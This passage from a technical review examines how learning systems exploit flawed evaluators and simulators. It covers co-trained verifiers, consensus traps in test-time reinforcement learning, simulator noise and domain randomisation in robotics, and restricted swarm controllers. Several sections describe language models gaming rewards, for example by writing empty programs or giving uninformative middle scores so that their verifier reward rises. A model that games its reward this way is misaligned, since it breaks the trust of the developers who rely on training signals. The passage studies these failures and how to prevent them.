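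Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence for this second effect in *V1*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs and to judge pairs of its own programs. Unit tests determined the rewards for both tasks, so the model's judgements never affected its reward for writing code. Even so, its first-attempt accuracy on three programming benchmarks was 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points higher than that of a model trained only to write code, with the same total number of outputs per problem.

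Another of their comparisons comes closer to isolating lag. Both versions trained the model to verify programs, but one used programs the model was currently writing and the other used programs it had written before training began. The version trained on current programs was better at picking the best of several candidates on every benchmark.

### Cycling

Retraining the evaluator can correct one exploit while reopening another. Suppose a policy can give honest answers, which are worth 1, or padded or falsely confident answers, which are worth 0. The evaluator initially scores honest answers 1, padded answers 3 and falsely confident answers 2. In each round, the policy adopts the behaviour with the highest score, people label the resulting answers, and the evaluator learns their true value. If the evaluator trains only on the latest labels, its scores for the other behaviours return to their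 original values, so the policy alternates between padding and false confidence.

| Round | Scores with latest labels only (honest, padded, confident) | Policy's choice | Scores with all labels kept (honest, padded, confident) | Policy's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 2 | Padded | 1, 3, 2 | Padded |
| 2 | 1, 0, 2 | Confident | 1, 0, 2 | Confident |
| 3 | 1, 3, 0 | Padded | 1, 0, 0 | Honest |
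| 4 | 1, 0, 2 | Confident | 1, 0, 0 | Honest |

Refitting the evaluator on only the latest labels corrects the current exploit each time, but the policy alternates indefinitely between two worthless behaviours. If the evaluator is fitted to all the labels instead, the policy settles on honest answers in the third round. Real evaluators forget more gradually than this one. The policy-as-leader method also fits the evaluator to recent data, but it changes the policy in small steps, which makes sudden jumps between behaviours less likely.

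Researchers in evolutionary computation have studied similar cycles in competitive coevolution, where two evolving populations determine each other's fitness. In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, Nolfi and Floreano evolved controllers for two Khepera robots, a predator with a camera and a prey that could move twice as fast. They repeated the experiment ten times in simulation, each time evolving two populations of 100 for 100 generations.

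The researchers looked for lasting progress by testing the best robot from each generation against the best opponents from every generation. Average performance did not improve over the 100 generations. The predators kept discovering, losing and rediscovering the same two kinds of strategy. During selection, each robot had competed against the best opponents from the ten previous generations, but this limited memory of past opponents did not stop the cycling.

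The usual remedy for cycling is to keep earlier champions as opponents. *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021) traces this to the Hall of Fame, a technique from 1997. Nolfi and Floreano found that testing against all previous champions reduced cycling but did not always produce better robots, and in one experiment ordinary coevolution tended to do better. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) reports that earlier competitive experiments had shown no evidence of long-term global progress.

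Keeping old data should help evaluators more than it helped these robots. Contests between populations can be intransitive, which *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) explains as meaning that a can beat b and b can beat c without a beating c. There may then be no best strategy for either side. But an evaluator that learns from the true quality of answers has a fixed target, since a padded answer has the same true quality in every round.

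Cycling is hard to detect from the training scores alone. A population's fitness depends on its current opponents, so a flat fitness curve can hide rapid change on both sides, a problem biologists call the Red Queen effect. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) describes populations that reuse a few mediocre solutions in a cycle that looks like competition. Scores from a changing evaluator have the same weakness, because those before and after a refit come from different evaluators. A fixed set of real trials makes the rounds comparable, as Nolfi and Floreano's tournament did for their robots.

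### Disengagement

According to *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020), disengagement occurs in coevolution when opponents become so easy that there is no incentive to adapt, or so hard that progress is impossible. Every member of a population then gets much the same result, so selection has little basis for favouring one over another. *Substitution of the Fittest* adds that disengagement is more likely when the problem favours one side.

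An evaluator that rejects everything has the same effect on a policy. Pan and colleagues produced one unintentionally when they modified a method in which a model checks and revises its own answers, replacing the correct answers it relied on with majority answers. During training on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the verifier came to reject nearly all answers, whether correct or wrong. Accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to almost zero, and first-attempt accuracy then collapsed too.

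They attribute the collapse to an imbalance in the training data. Solutions that reached the majority answer were similar, while the others were wrong in many different ways, so the verifier learned the features of wrong solutions and stopped being able to recognise correct ones. CoVerRL trains the verifier on equal numbers of examples labelled correct and incorrect, and it remained stable on the same model. It also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so this comparison does not show how much the balancing contributed.

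### Collusion

Two learners can also earn high rewards by staying with easy cases. Researchers call this collusion, although it requires no intention or communication. In *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, Blair and Pollack describe it in programs that learn games by playing each other. The players may draw repeatedly, take turns giving each other easy wins, or keep playing one narrow kind of game. If opponents often choose a certain kind, a player benefits from getting good at it, and then has reason to choose it too. Both players then look successful but remain weak at other kinds of game.

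Blair and Pollack argue that some games make this difficult. They trained a backgammon network by playing it against randomly altered copies of itself and moving its parameters 5% of the way towards any copy that won enough games. After 100,000 generations, it won 40% of its games against a strong program that had learned from human expert preferences. They think their very simple learning method was helped by the fact that backgammon has no draws and its dice force players into a wide range of positions. Sklar, Blair and Pollack raise the possibility that collusion could occur when teaching software learns from its students as they learn from it.

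Singh and colleagues identify a similar risk in training one model to both write and verify code. The verifier earns full reward for confidently rejecting two programs that both fail the tests, and empty programs are the easiest to reject. Training can therefore make the model write empty or obviously wrong programs. Accurate labels do not prevent this, since the unit tests already label these programs correctly. The problem is which cases count towards the verifier's reward. To avoid this, V1 trains the verifier only on pairs that include at least one correct program, so a model that produces only empty programs earns nothing for verification.

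The verifier can also find an easy option without any help from the policy. In V1 it gives each program a score v between 0 and 1, and the target y is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 otherwise. If the reward were simply 1 − |v − y|, a score of 0.5 for every program would always earn half the maximum. Singh and colleagues observed that verifiers settled on such safe middle scores, which say nothing about which program is better. They therefore give no reward unless the score is within 0.2 of the target:

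reward = 1 − |v − y| if |v − y| ≤ 0.2, and 0 otherwise

A score of 0.5 now receives no reward. The improvements reported for V1 come from the complete method, so they do not show how much each safeguard contributed.

### Shared error

When a policy and its evaluator learn from the same mistaken label, they can agree and both be wrong. The risk is greatest when the label is the model's own majority answer, as in test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which rewards each answer that matches the majority and penalises the rest. Pan et al. and Li et al. both set out to improve TTRL.

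Rewarding answers that match the majority can work well even when the majority is wrong. Suppose that 8 of 64 answers agree on the same wrong result, 2 are correct, and the other 54 are wrong in various ways. Training wrongly rewards the 8 and penalises the 2, but it rightly penalises the 54, so 84% of the rewards are accurate. But training also makes the model more consistent. If 60 of the 64 answers later give the same wrong result, one is correct and three are wrong in other ways, only 5% of the rewards are accurate.

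Pan and colleagues call this the consensus trap. In their TTRL run on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, reward accuracy fell from nearly 95% to about 80%, while the majority answer was right only about 70% of the time and did not improve. Discarding questions with a weak majority helped at first, but the advantage faded as the model became more consistent, because wrong answers then had strong majorities too.

CoVerRL has the model check the reasoning behind the majority answer, and drops the question unless more than half of the checks are positive. The verifier's training labels also come from the vote, so it learns to accept the majority answer and reject the least common one. These labels are often wrong for individual questions, but they contain enough information for the verifier to improve. Over training, the share of wrong solutions it filtered out rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while it discarded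 about 5% of correct ones. Reward accuracy stayed above 90%.

On benchmarks with known answers, CoVerRL's first-attempt accuracy exceeded TTRL's by 2.7 to 3.8 percentage points on average across three models. However, the improved verifier still accepted about half of the wrong solutions. The verifier also depended on written reasoning. When the researchers turned off the model's extended reasoning, its checks shrank within 100 training steps from more than 500 tokens to bare verdicts such as "The answer is correct", and its accuracy fell.

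Wang and colleagues warn more generally in their survey that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other can make their shared blind spots persist instead of removing them. An independent source of labels is the most direct protection, because it can reveal errors that both models make.

### Where the evaluator's new labels come from

When the new labels come from reality, as in Rajeswaran et al. and V1, they can expose an error that the policy and evaluator share. Lag, cycling and collusion are still possible because correct labels may arrive too late, disappear from the data or cover only easy cases. The equilibrium theorem applies only in this case, since it requires the model to predict what actually happens when the policy acts.

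When the labels come from models, retraining the evaluator can keep it up to date without making it more accurate. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, trained a critic to suggest revisions to another model's writing. A third model scored whether each suggestion identified a real weakness and whether the revision fixed it. They alternated between adapting the critic to the current writer and training the writer to prefer its revised drafts. This raised the writer's score on a writing benchmark from 72.33 to 76.72, and an adapting critic did better than a fixed one. An automated evaluator also scored the benchmark, so the gain does not show that human readers would prefer the results.

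Some methods combine the two sources. *Sci-CoE* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to answer science questions and to write instructions for checking the answers, which a separate, fixed model applied. Training began with true answers for 1% to 10% of the questions. In this stage, a check earned more reward the more wrong answers it rejected, but lost reward if it rejected any correct one. Training then moved to unlabelled questions, where answers that passed more than about 80% of the checks were treated as correct. Another reward, for varied checks, discouraged the model from writing many versions of the same trivial test. The early labels help the model learn to write sound checks, but the later stage has no true answers to expose a mistake that most of the checks share.

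An adversarial objective rewards the evaluator for opposing the policy. This encourages the evaluator to find weaknesses, but it can also earn reward by marking down good behaviour unless its claims are constrained by facts. One way to constrain them is to check the faults it alleges. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier method, RLAC, in which an adversarial critic proposes likely faults in an answer and an external verifier decides whether they are present.

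## Adding noise and varying the simulator

A frozen simulator has the same errors in every trial, so a controller can rely on them. The oldest remedy in evolutionary robotics is to change the simulator between trials, by adding random noise to the simulated sensors and motors or by redrawing physical properties such as friction. An exploit then has to work in most versions of the simulator to earn a high average score. However, a controller can still exploit errors that all the versions share.

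### Why variation helps

Suppose a controller runs in n versions of a simulator. For a behaviour x, let b(x) be the error that all the versions have in common, and let eᵢ(x) be the extra error in version i, which averages zero over all the versions the designer could draw. The average score is then

average E(x) = V(x) + b(x) + [e₁(x) + … + eₙ(x)] / n

For any given behaviour, the last term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but b(x) stays the same. The invented numbers below show how this affects training. The varied simulator redraws the floor's friction in each trial. The first exploit works only at friction values that come up in 5% of trials, and the fast gait stays upright in only 30%.

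| Behaviour | Score in one fixed simulator | Average score with varied friction | Value on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit that needs a precise friction value | 8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Exploit that works at any friction | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Cautious gait | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fast gait that needs good grip | 5 | 1.5 | 5 |

In the fixed simulator, both exploits outscore both gaits. Varying the friction reduces the first exploit's score to almost nothing. If the simulator had no other fault, training would now select the cautious gait, which scores 2 on the robot. It would still miss the fast gait, which works on the real floor but makes the robot fall on most of the simulated ones. But the second exploit still scores 8. To remove it, the designer would have to vary the part of the simulator that contains the error, which requires at least suspecting where the error is.

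### Three noise levels on a small robot

Jakobi and colleagues tested the effect of simulated noise on two tasks with the Khepera robot. One was the obstacle avoidance described earlier. In the other, the robot started at one end of a 110 by 70 cm arena and had to reach a desk lamp at the other. For each task they ran evolution five times at each of three noise levels: none, the level they measured on the real sensors and motors, and twice that level. They then copied the evolved controllers to the robot. They found no obvious objective measure, so they used their own judgement to score each controller out of ten, once for how well it behaved in simulation and once for how closely the robot's behaviour matched the simulation.

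| Task | Noise in simulation | Average quality in simulation | Average match with the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | None | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Obstacle avoidance | As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Obstacle avoidance | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Light seeking | None | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Light seeking | As measured | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Light seeking | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The measured noise level gave the closest match in both tasks. When the simulator had less noise than the real robot, the controllers evolved in it generally moved more erratically on the robot. When it had more noise, they usually moved less erratically or responded less.

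Quality in simulation was also highest at the measured noise level. According to Jakobi and colleagues, it was lower without noise because evolution tended to produce hit-or-miss strategies, which scored extremely well or extremely badly depending on where the robot started. It was lower with double noise because each fitness evaluation consisted of only two trials, so the same controller could receive very different scores from one evaluation to the next, and selection partly depended on luck. They consider it a coincidence that the same noise level was best for both quality and transfer.

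These averages are rough because each condition had five runs and the people who built the simulator gave the scores. The match scores for individual obstacle avoiders ranged from 4 to 8 without noise and from 7 to 9 with measured noise. Still, the measured level averaged more than a point higher than the others in both tasks. It is much less clear whether too little noise is worse than too much, since each scored slightly higher than the other in one task.

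A light seeker evolved with double noise had the lowest match score in the study, 2 out of 10. Its neural network used two light sensors, one on each side of the robot, and each sensor drove the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors received only a little light. The network divided sensor readings into bands, and at normal noise levels the two readings were never high enough at the same time to drive both wheels forward. With double noise, random fluctuations occasionally pushed both readings out of the lowest band together, and the simulated robot advanced. Without these fluctuations, the real robot jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

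This controller depended on the added noise, an inaccuracy in the simulator, just as the ninety-degree turner had depended on the absence of noise. Without this controller, the average match for double-noise light seekers would rise from 5.4 to about 6.3, above the score for no noise. The ranking of too much and too little noise therefore depends on a single run.

### Choosing the amount and kind of noise

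Meeden (1998), in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, advises designers who can't match the real noise exactly to use too much rather than too little, because a learning algorithm may exploit regularities that exist only in the simulator. The failed light seeker is a counterexample, though it is the only double-noise controller that Jakobi and colleagues describe as depending on the noise.

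Meeden's own experiments suggest that the structure of the noise matters as well as its amount. Simulators usually give each sensor independent noise. She placed two real light sensors an inch apart and recorded them for a minute at a time. In a dim room their readings had a correlation of 98%, but one foot from a bright bulb the correlation was only 5%. The difference can matter to a controller because combining several sensors cancels out independent noise but not shared noise.

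She then evolved controllers that turned a Khepera on the spot to face a light, using either independent noise alone or a mixture of shared and independent noise, with ten runs per condition. After evolution in simulation, the controllers continued to evolve on the physical robot. With 5% total noise, the final score on the robot was 0.795 for the mixture and 0.763 for independent noise. With 10%, the scores were 0.770 and 0.757, so the lower level did better with both kinds of noise. Performance dropped sharply with both kinds immediately after transfer, and the difference between them at 5% was statistically significant only after the extra evolution on the robot.

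*Revisiting the Use of Noise in Evolutionary Robotics* (Du Plessis, Phillips and Pretorius, 2022) also found no single best noise setting, in this case for a maze-navigating robot. The study separated two causes of the reality gap, the robot's own inconsistency and the simulator's inaccuracy, and found that they called for different noise levels. Noise clearly improved transfer to the real robot, but its benefit was limited under some conditions.

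Too much variation can also hide which controllers are better, as it did in the double-noise runs. Carvalho and Nolfi (2022), in *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*, measure this by evaluating every controller in a population twice and comparing its two ranks. With s controllers,

impact of variation = average of |first rank − second rank| / (s − 1)

The measure is 0 when variation leaves the ranking unchanged and about 0.33 when the ranking is pure chance. In experiments with five simulated walking and hopping robots, evolution tolerated variation that had a very high impact on the ranking. Robots evolved with variation often outperformed those evolved without it, even in tests that had none. Evolution tolerated noise in the robots' movements much better than random starting postures. Scoring each controller over several trials makes its rank more reliable, but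 this did not always improve the final result. These results concern how well evolution searches. The study used no physical robots, so it did not test whether the controllers transfer to them.

### Minimal simulations

Jakobi later developed the use of noise into a method for building simulators called minimal simulation. Its central idea, as Meeden describes it, is that the designer accurately models only the features of the world that the controller needs for the task. The designer fills in all other features arbitrarily and makes them so unreliable that no successful controller could depend on them.

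In *Stochastic Ontogenesis in Evolutionary Robotics*, Stanton sets out the two conditions behind the method. First, everything in the simulator except the features that the behaviour needs, called the base set, must vary randomly from trial to trial, so that a controller can reliably score well only by using the base set. Second, the base set must also vary, so that a controller can't exploit the details of how one simulator represents it.

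In obstacle avoidance, for example, the base set might consist of how a sensor reading rises as a wall gets closer and how the wheels move the robot. The simulator would vary both slightly, because no measurement of them is perfect. The effects of a collision lie outside the base set, so the simulator could stop the robot in one trial, spin it in the next and slide it along the wall in a third. A controller that used collisions would then do well only occasionally. Evolution would favour controllers that avoided them, so the designer would not have to work out how real collisions behave.

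*Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) reports two sets of experiments with this method. In one, the evolved controllers enabled a gantry robot to distinguish a triangle from a square by sight and steer towards the triangle under extremely noisy real-world conditions. In both sets, controllers that reliably performed well in simulation behaved very robustly in reality.

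To use this method, the designer must know in advance what the behaviour will need. Meeden points out that this limits the chance of evolution finding a useful feature nobody expected. The base set also remains a possible source of shared error, which random variation elsewhere won't reveal.

Stanton tried to avoid this guesswork by adding noise to the controller instead of the simulator. Each time a simulated four-legged robot tried to cross a wall of varying height, the connection strengths in its neural network changed slightly at random. Stanton compared 20 evolutionary runs with this noise against 20 without it, then tested both groups on floors with randomly varying friction, which neither had been evolved on. The controllers evolved without noise performed worse on these floors than on the normal one, while those evolved with noise showed no significant change. Varying friction is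 only a stand-in for the reality gap, and the experiment included no physical robot.

### Domain randomisation

Researchers who train robots with reinforcement learning also vary the simulator, and they call this domain randomisation. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, define it in terms of a list of physical parameters ξ, such as masses, friction coefficients and sensor noise. At the start of each training episode, the simulator draws new values for ξ from a distribution ν. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

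average over ξ drawn from ν of E(π, ξ)

where E(π, ξ) is the policy's score in the simulator with parameters ξ.

According to Fickinger and colleagues, Sadeghi and Levine were the first to show, in 2016, that a vision-based policy trained with domain randomisation on only synthetic images could fly a real quadrotor (a small four-rotor aircraft) without further training. The approach later worked for robot hands and legged robots.

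In its original form, the designer picks a broad range for each parameter and draws values evenly from it. Broad ranges make it more likely that some simulated version resembles the real robot, but they also force the policy to cope with many robots that don't exist. Fickinger and colleagues discuss a theoretical bound on the cost. Let M be the number of candidate simulators and H the number of steps in an episode. If the simulators are clearly distinguishable, the policy's shortfall on the real system, relative to the best possible policy, is at most proportional to

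M³ · log(MH)

Doubling the number of candidates makes this bound more than eight times larger. The actual shortfall may be much smaller than the bound, but the guarantee weakens as the range of simulators grows.

Designers can narrow the range using recordings from the real robot. In offline domain randomisation, they collect the recordings before training and choose the distribution of parameters that makes the recorded movements most probable. If the distribution is normal with mean μ and covariance Σ, the method maximises

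sum over recorded steps of log[average over ξ of P(next state | state, action, ξ)]

P is the probability that a simulator with parameters ξ assigns to what the robot actually did next. Fickinger and colleagues report that policies trained with fitted distributions transferred better than those trained with hand-chosen ranges.

With enough data, the fitted mean provably converges to the robot's true parameters and the covariance converges to zero. In the limit, the method therefore stops randomising and only estimates the robot's parameters. The proof assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the real robot exactly and that the recordings can distinguish this setting from the others. It does not apply if the simulator's equations omit something, because then every setting is wrong.

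### The cost of caution

Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) write in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that excessive domain randomisation makes policies conservative. They say it has fallen out of practice as teams have returned to system identification, the careful measurement of properties such as joint friction, rotor inertia and control delays. The fast gait in the table above illustrates the problem, since training rejects it for failing on many simulated robots even though it suits the real one.

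Morgenstein and colleagues' article is a position paper from the robot maker Apptronik and the University of Texas at Austin. It cites one earlier study of two-legged walking for the claim about conservatism and does not survey current practice. Fickinger and colleagues, by contrast, still describe domain randomisation as one of the most widely used approaches. Morgenstein and colleagues are mainly concerned with large humanoids, for which the balance may be different.

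System identification can tie a team to the simulator it has already calibrated, because measurements tuned to one simulator may not carry over to another. An accurate simulator can also make learning harder, particularly for heavy robots. A policy usually starts by trying random joint positions, and the motors need a certain stiffness to reach these positions against gravity. If every dimension of a robot grows by a factor c, the required stiffness grows as c⁴ but the maximum torque of its motors grows only as c³, so the stiffness needed per unit of available torque grows in proportion to c. On a large robot, random commands quickly push the motors to their limits, and the policy learns little from these commands.

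Morgenstein and colleagues solved this for Apptronik's Apollo humanoid by using two simulators in turn. A policy first learned to walk in a deliberately unrealistic simulator, with low stiffness and no joint friction, delay or torque limits. During this training, a separate model learned to predict the robot's next pose. A second policy then learned to imitate the predicted poses in a simulator that the team had checked against the physical robot. With this second policy, the real Apollo walked without further training.

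The accurate simulator filters out exploits of the unrealistic physics unless the second policy can reproduce the resulting poses under more realistic physics. The paper shows that this approach can work on one robot, but not that it works better than domain randomisation, because it does not compare the two.

### Randomised tools for language agents

Language agents are language models that act through tools, such as programs that search a database or send a request to another service. Developers often train these agents with clean, simulated tools, but the agents then encounter messier ones in use. Varying the tools during training closely resembles domain randomisation. A related method uses ensembles of evaluators to vary the model that scores the policy.

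*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with 22 kinds of disturbance, based on bug reports from widely used agent software and on published studies. Some add typing errors to the user's request or rephrase it. Some add a duplicate tool with the same name or describe a tool's cost and speed misleadingly. Others return a runtime error, such as a timeout, in response to the agent's first tool call.

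The researchers tested 21 models. Typing errors and rephrasing reduced their accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, but misleading descriptions reduced it by about 40 points and runtime errors by about 30. Models often chose a tool because its name suggested it was fast or cheap, even when its description listed a higher cost. Larger models were not consistently more robust.

They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 examples, each containing one of the 16 disturbances that can be written into a static example, which do not include runtime errors. They trained a comparison model from the same starting point with the same method, but on clean examples.

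| Test condition | Accuracy after clean training | Accuracy after varied training |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| All disturbances | 40.4% | 46.3% |

Varied training did not reduce accuracy on undisturbed tasks, so there was no sign of the excessive caution seen in robots. The variation reduced the loss from misleading descriptions from 45.0 to 33.1 points, but had no effect on the loss from duplicate tools.

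The loss from runtime errors also fell, from 31.5 to 23.1 points, although the model had never seen such errors in training. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues attribute this to persistence. After clean training, the model failed 808 of the runtime-error tasks and gave up on 380 of them without calling a tool again. After varied training, it failed 702 and gave up on about 240. Wrong calls rose slightly, from 428 to about 462, so the model retried more often but not always correctly.

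A further experiment tested how much training on some disturbances helps with others. A model trained only with altered requests and duplicate tools correctly answered 23.0% of the tasks with misleading descriptions, compared with 18.8% after clean training. Including misleading descriptions in a training set of the same size raised this to 30.3%, so most of the benefit came from training on the disturbance being tested.

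All of these tests ran in simulation. The test program inserted every runtime error at the first call and gave full credit for a correct second call. With a live service, repeating a request after a failed login may not help, so a policy that always retries could look better in these tests than it would in real use.

### Randomised search results

A second group tested its policy on the live web. In *VideoResearchAgent*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by finding and watching online videos. Live video searches took 13 seconds on average and failed about a quarter of the time, so they built a local substitute with 43,751 videos that answered in less than half a second.

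A fixed collection of this kind is more orderly than the web. The relevant video often appears near the top of the results, so a policy can learn to rely on the first result without checking it. To prevent this, the researchers randomly changed the results of every search. They reordered the results, added irrelevant videos, altered the descriptions and sometimes removed the relevant video. The policy could not see which changes had been made, but it could still open and watch every video listed.

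They trained with and without these changes and tested both versions on 63 questions using the live web. Scores in training rose in both cases. On the live web, accuracy rose by an average of 0.39 percentage points per ten training steps with randomised results and by 0.05 points with fixed ones. Over the full 70 steps, that difference amounts to only about 2.4 points, or one to two of the 63 questions.

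On the full set of 210 questions, training with randomised results raised accuracy from 36.7% to 40.5%, an increase of eight questions. The comparison doesn't include training with fixed results, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the randomisation. Because the test was live, this evidence is more relevant to real use than the results for randomised tools, but the measured benefit is small.

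### Varied users and realistic users

Training a conversational assistant requires users for it to talk to, and a second language model often simulates them. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) compared several of these user simulators in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, then tested some of the resulting assistants with human users.

Their simplest simulator was a language model instructed to play a user who wanted something specific. A second version began each conversation with a real person's opening message. A third added a random persona, such as an impatient user who expects short answers. The researchers trained the fourth on messages that real people had written to chatbots. They used each simulator to train the same 3-billion-parameter assistant, with the same language models as judges.

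On WildBench, a test based on 1,024 real conversations, other language models compared the trained assistants' answers with those of the untrained assistant.

| Simulator used in training | Win rate against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|
| Role-play | 55.4% |
| Role-play with real opening messages | 59.9% |
| Role-play with real opening messages and random personas | 61.3% |
| Model trained on real users' messages | 68.4% |

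Random personas are the closest equivalent here to domain randomisation, and they added little. The assistant trained with personas won 51.0% of the time (±2.8 points) against the one trained with only real opening messages. Both lost clearly to the assistant trained with the simulator based on real messages.

This is probably because all the role-played users shared the same errors. Language models in this role tend to be cooperative, predictable and well organised, whereas people leave things out, rephrase confusingly and get frustrated. A persona can change the tone of a role-played user without changing these habits. Using a larger, more capable model to role-play the personas didn't significantly improve results either. By contrast, when the simulator was trained on real messages, enlarging it from 14 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate from 68.4% to 75.0%.

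In the human study, 283 participants wrote blog posts, creative pieces or personal statements with two anonymous assistants side by side and chose the better response at each turn. The assistant trained with simple role-play won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is indistinguishable from chance. The assistant trained with the simulator based on real messages won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the role-play assistant.

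Nothing in the language-model judges' scores suggested that simple role-play would fail. With its own simulated user, the role-play assistant improved from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With a new simulator, trained on a separate set of real messages, it still improved from 61.1 to 73.0. The assistant that the human participants preferred scored 82.8 in that second test, so the test did identify the better of the two, though it greatly overstated what role-play had achieved. The human study did not include the persona-trained assistant, so the only evidence for the small benefit of varied personas is the language-model judges' scores.

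## Limiting how far the policy can search

Randomising a simulator does not remove errors that all its versions share. Designers can also leave the evaluator unchanged and limit the policy's opportunity to find the evaluator's errors. In the earlier numerical example, searching too many candidates made an exploit the likely winner. Designers can limit the search by restricting the policy's possible behaviours, stopping training early, or penalising distance from a trusted starting policy.

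### Robot swarms built from modules

Much of the robotics evidence comes from IRIDIA, the artificial intelligence laboratory of the Université libre de Bruxelles, which designs control software for swarms of e-pucks, two-wheeled robots about five centimetres tall. All the robots in a swarm run the same controller, and the designer has to find behaviour for each robot that produces a collective result, such as gathering in one place.

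The usual evolutionary method trains a neural network that turns sensor readings into wheel speeds. IRIDIA's alternative, AutoMoDe, assembles controllers from twelve modules that people wrote in advance with no particular task in mind. Six are simple behaviours: exploring, stopping, and moving towards or away from light or other robots. The other six are conditions for switching between behaviours, such as a black floor or a certain number of neighbours. An optimisation algorithm chooses the behaviours, links them with conditions and sets their parameters. A controller for gathering on a black patch might explore until the floor turns black and then stop. Such a controller has far less freedom than a neural network to adapt its wheel speeds to a quirk of the simulator.

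*AutoMoDe-Chocolate* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2015) tested two versions of this method, Vanilla and Chocolate. It first compared Vanilla with EvoStick, a standard method for evolving neural networks, and with five human designers, who worked both with complete freedom and with only the twelve modules. The designers had four hours per task, while the automatic methods had 200,000 simulation runs. Each method was then run ten times on each of five tasks with a swarm of 20 real robots.

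Across the tasks, the designers who used only the modules got the best results on the robots, followed by Vanilla. Both did significantly better than EvoStick and the unrestricted designers. Francesca and colleagues had expected complete freedom to help the designers. The modules were not better for every task, since EvoStick beat Vanilla when the robots had to spread out into the largest possible network.

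Chocolate uses the same modules as Vanilla but searches their combinations with a stronger optimisation algorithm. In a second round of tests on real robots, it outperformed both Vanilla and the designers who used only the modules. More effective optimisation therefore improved real results when the search space was restricted. Only the limit on available behaviours explains Chocolate's success, and limiting the effort spent on search is a different remedy.

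### Nine ways to evolve a neural network

Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) later ran a larger comparison in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*. They tested Chocolate against nine methods for evolving neural networks: EvoStick and eight variants of three more sophisticated algorithms. As a lower bound, they included a random walk, in which each robot drives straight until it meets an obstacle, turns for a random time and drives on.

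The five tasks included gathering on a black patch, travelling between food sources and a nest, and passing through a gate in the right direction. Each method produced ten controllers per task, using up to 200,000 simulation runs for each, and the researchers tested the controllers on 20 e-puck robots in an arena of 4.91 m². All the methods trained with simulated noise and random starting conditions, so any reality gap remained despite these precautions.

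In simulation, the neural networks performed about as well as Chocolate and occasionally better. All ten design methods did worse on the robots, but the networks' performance dropped much further than Chocolate's. There, all nine network methods were significantly worse than Chocolate and only marginally better than the random walk. The more sophisticated algorithms had no practical advantage over EvoStick. *Observing the Effects of Overdesign in the Automatic Design of Control Software* (Birattari, Delhaisse and colleagues, 2016) reports a clearer trade-off in earlier experiments, where restricted controllers scored lower than networks in simulation but higher in reality.

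Hasselmann and colleagues suggest physical reasons for the networks' failures. Simulated robots slipped past each other and along the walls, but real ones got stuck and formed clusters. The simulator also treated all the robots as identical. Real sensors and motors differ slightly, so orderly circular movements became irregular. Both problems grew worse as robots crowded together.

The random walk performed about equally well in simulation and reality. Hasselmann and colleagues take this as evidence that the simulator was reasonably accurate and that the gap arose from optimisation. The evidence is incomplete because the simulator was least accurate when robots crowded together, and robots moving at random probably do this less than robots that have evolved to gather.

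### Bias, variance and the choice of modules

The IRIDIA researchers explain these results with the bias–variance trade-off from statistics. If someone fits the same kind of model to many different samples of data, its average squared prediction error is

bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far the average prediction is from the truth, and variance is how much the prediction changes from one sample to another. A very simple model has high bias because it can't represent the true pattern, while a very flexible one has high variance because it also fits accidental features of its sample. Total error is usually lowest in between.

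In this analogy, the simulator is the sample and the physical robot is new data. A neural network can represent a wide range of behaviours, including some that work only because of accidental features of the simulator. The modules add bias, since they may be unable to express the best behaviour, but they reduce variance by excluding many behaviours that depend on such features.

The analogy is imperfect. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert distinguishes overfitting from over-optimisation. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy improves at the evaluator's task, even on new examples, but that task differs from the real one. The swarm results fit over-optimisation better, because the neural networks also scored well in simulation runs after training. More simulation with the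 same friction model would not have revealed that real robots stick to walls.

A smaller controller is not necessarily safer. Two of the algorithms in the 2021 study each evolved a network with 50 connection weights and another with about 350, yet all the networks performed similarly badly on the robots. Unlike the networks, the modules contain behaviours that designers chose to be useful on an e-puck, so the experiments do not separate the benefit of having few options from the benefit of having well-chosen ones.

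### Stopping before the search goes wrong

Early stopping leaves the search space as it is and ends training sooner. Birattari and colleagues tested whether this could help, using EvoStick and a swarm of 20 e-pucks that had to gather on one of two black patches within four minutes. The score was

max(N₁, N₂) / 20

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of robots on each patch at the end. The researchers ran evolution 30 times for 256 generations and saved the best network at generations 4, 16, 64 and 256. They then tested each saved network once in simulation and once on the robots.

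Between generations 64 and 256, the average score rose in simulation and fell on the robots, and both changes were statistically significant. Birattari and colleagues call this overdesign and suggest that early stopping could help, though they tested only one method on one task. Finding the better stopping point also took 120 runs with the physical swarm. The simulated score was still rising at the end, so it could not have shown when to stop.

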